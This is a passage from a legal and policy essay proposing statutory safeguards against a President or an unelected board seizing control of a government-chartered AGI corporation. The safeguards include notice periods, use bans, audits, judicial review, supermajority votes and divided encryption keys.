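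**Procedural duties.** By law, the President must give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

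A waiting period would do more good if it applied to a model's release. The corporation could publish its test results, or send secret ones to Congress, and then wait 30 days before releasing the model. Congress, allies and the corporation's own researchers would have time to react. But in a war, a month's delay might be intolerable, and the President would have a strong argument that it interfered with military command. An exception for emergencies would answer that argument but would be easy to abuse.

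**Limits on use.** Congress could ban certain uses outright, such as training the model to be loyal to a particular person or using it to monitor Americans without a warrant. These bans would bind the President's directors as much as anyone else's, and Congress could write them to apply even after the model has left the corporation.

A charter's protections need precise wording. In the African Development Foundation's case, Judge Leon ruled against Marocco's appointment but rejected the claims about dismantling the foundation. Under its statute, the foundation was supposed to strengthen friendship with the people of Africa and support local self-help, and Leon thought that firing the staff did not clearly violate such a general instruction. One of the claims in that case required a "specific prohibition" in the statute. A charter that required the corporation to develop AGI safely would have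 the same weakness. A clause forbidding anyone to copy the weights before a recorded vote of the board would be much easier to enforce.

**Audits.** A charter could copy the outside supervision that Congress set up for the 2008 bank rescue. Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, to monitor the spending. It also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel that reported every 30 days, and made the money available in stages. An AGI corporation could have auditors who test its models and check its security logs. They could not veto a model's release, but a President would find it harder to hide one from them. The GAO should do the more sensitive audits, because a President can dismiss an inspector general but not the head of the GAO.

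Congress could also fund one large training run at a time. Each step up in scale would then need a new law, which a President could veto but not enact alone.

**Judicial review.** An AGI charter should provide for judicial review. The 2008 law is a poor model because it largely blocked review of the Treasury's decisions. Leon rejected one of the African foundation claims because the plaintiffs had challenged a general dismantling rather than a single, definite decision. The charter could avoid that problem by defining each release or transfer as a final decision. It could also send challenges straight to an appeals court and suspend the transfer until the court rules or a short deadline passes. Finally, it could copy the remedy in the Vacancies Act, which gives unlawful acts "no force or effect." Leon cited that remedy in an order that reached beyond the plaintiffs.

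Someone must still have the right to sue. Federal courts hear suits only from people whom a decision concretely harms, and if a transfer to the armed forces is secret, there may be nobody who can prove such harm.

**A clause that ends the corporation's powers.** After *Slaughter*, a court that strikes down one part of a charter will probably leave the rest in force. Congress could instead provide in the charter that, if a court strikes down the directors' protection from removal or the supermajority rule, the corporation loses its authority to train larger models or release any model until Congress votes again. In 2020 Justice Kavanaugh wrote, for a plurality, that courts should follow such a clause if it is explicit. The clause would prevent a President from inheriting powers that Congress had meant for an independent board, but it would also give opponents of the project a reason to sue.

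### What a replaced board could undo

If a President replaced the five presidential directors with loyal ones, the new directors could repeal any safety policy that the old board had adopted by majority vote. The important rules therefore need to be in the statute. Even then, the new directors could follow some of those rules in form only.

| Safeguard | Could the new directors undo it? | Could it paralyze the project? |
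|---|---|---|
| Safety policy adopted by the board | Yes, by majority vote | No |
| Quorum of five | No | Yes, if five seats are empty |
| Seven votes out of nine to release a model | No, but they need only two more votes | Yes, if three directors refuse or three seats are empty |
| Senate consent for directors | No | Yes, if vacancies last long enough |
| Test report and 30-day wait | No, but they could file a thin report | It would delay each release |
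| Specific bans on use | No, but they could break a ban in secret | Only if the bans were too broad |
| Outside audits | No, but they could be slow to cooperate | No |
| Fast judicial review | No | For as long as a court suspends a release |
| Separate funding for each training run | No | Yes, if Congress or the President blocks the next bill |
| Loss of powers if a court strikes a safeguard | No | Yes, until Congress votes again |

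In the earlier example of the safety officer who refuses to approve a model, the seven-vote rule and the waiting period would keep five loyal directors from lawfully releasing it within the week, even if they overruled the officer on the first day. They would need two more votes from the universities' and academies' directors. Those directors' appointments are legally doubtful, so Congress might prefer to have the President appoint nine directors and to limit each party's seats. The President would then have to win over at least two directors from outside the President's party.

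Officials might ignore the rules and take the weights. Department of Government Efficiency staff entered the Institute of Peace's headquarters in 2025 while the institute's legal status was still in dispute. The corporation could guard against a similar takeover by encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several people in different places. Officials who seized the building would then need help from the key holders, who might refuse. But if too few key holders were available, the corporation could lose the use of its own model.

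### Would the board be dangerous too?

The most serious objection to shielding a board from the President is that the unelected board would itself hold dangerous power. If an obedient AGI could free a President from needing other people's cooperation, it could do the same for nine directors. They might favor their own political side or former employers, or train the model to help them stay in control. Andrew Jackson's supporters objected to the Second Bank of the United States for similar reasons, and a board whose AGI could design weapons would be more dangerous than the bank was.

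Rao raises a narrower version of the objection in her dissent in Aviel's case. Even someone who disliked Trump's plan for the Inter-American Foundation might be uneasy about the foundation having a chief executive with no superior. Losing the President's supervision would be far more dangerous if that executive controlled an AGI rather than a few development grants.

Requiring seven of the nine directors to approve a release reduces the risk of a plot, because any director who knew of it might expose it. But directors who come from the same few universities and companies may share blind spots. Congress can impeach directors or abolish the corporation, but both are slow, and a President could veto the bill to abolish it.

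A better reply is to give the board only the power to refuse. The charter could require both the board and the President to approve any release or military use, and let either of them stop one. The directors then could not use the model on their own authority, and they would face the same bans, audits and lawsuits. A President would have less reason to complain that the board is a rival government, although courts might still object to its veto over military use.

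Directors also exercise power when they refuse. If a rival country were attacking American networks and the AGI could stop the attack, three directors could leave the country undefended by refusing to use it. They could also withhold a medical discovery because they feared people might misuse the same model. Supporters of presidential control would say that an elected official should make these choices, especially when people could die because of a delay.

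Congress could allow the President to override the board for a few days to answer an armed attack, with immediate notice to Congress and no extension without a vote. A President might interpret "armed attack" too broadly, and a few days would be enough to copy the weights. To limit that risk, the corporation could run the model for the armed forces on its own computers and keep the weights there. The override would then give the President temporary use of the AGI but not a permanent copy.
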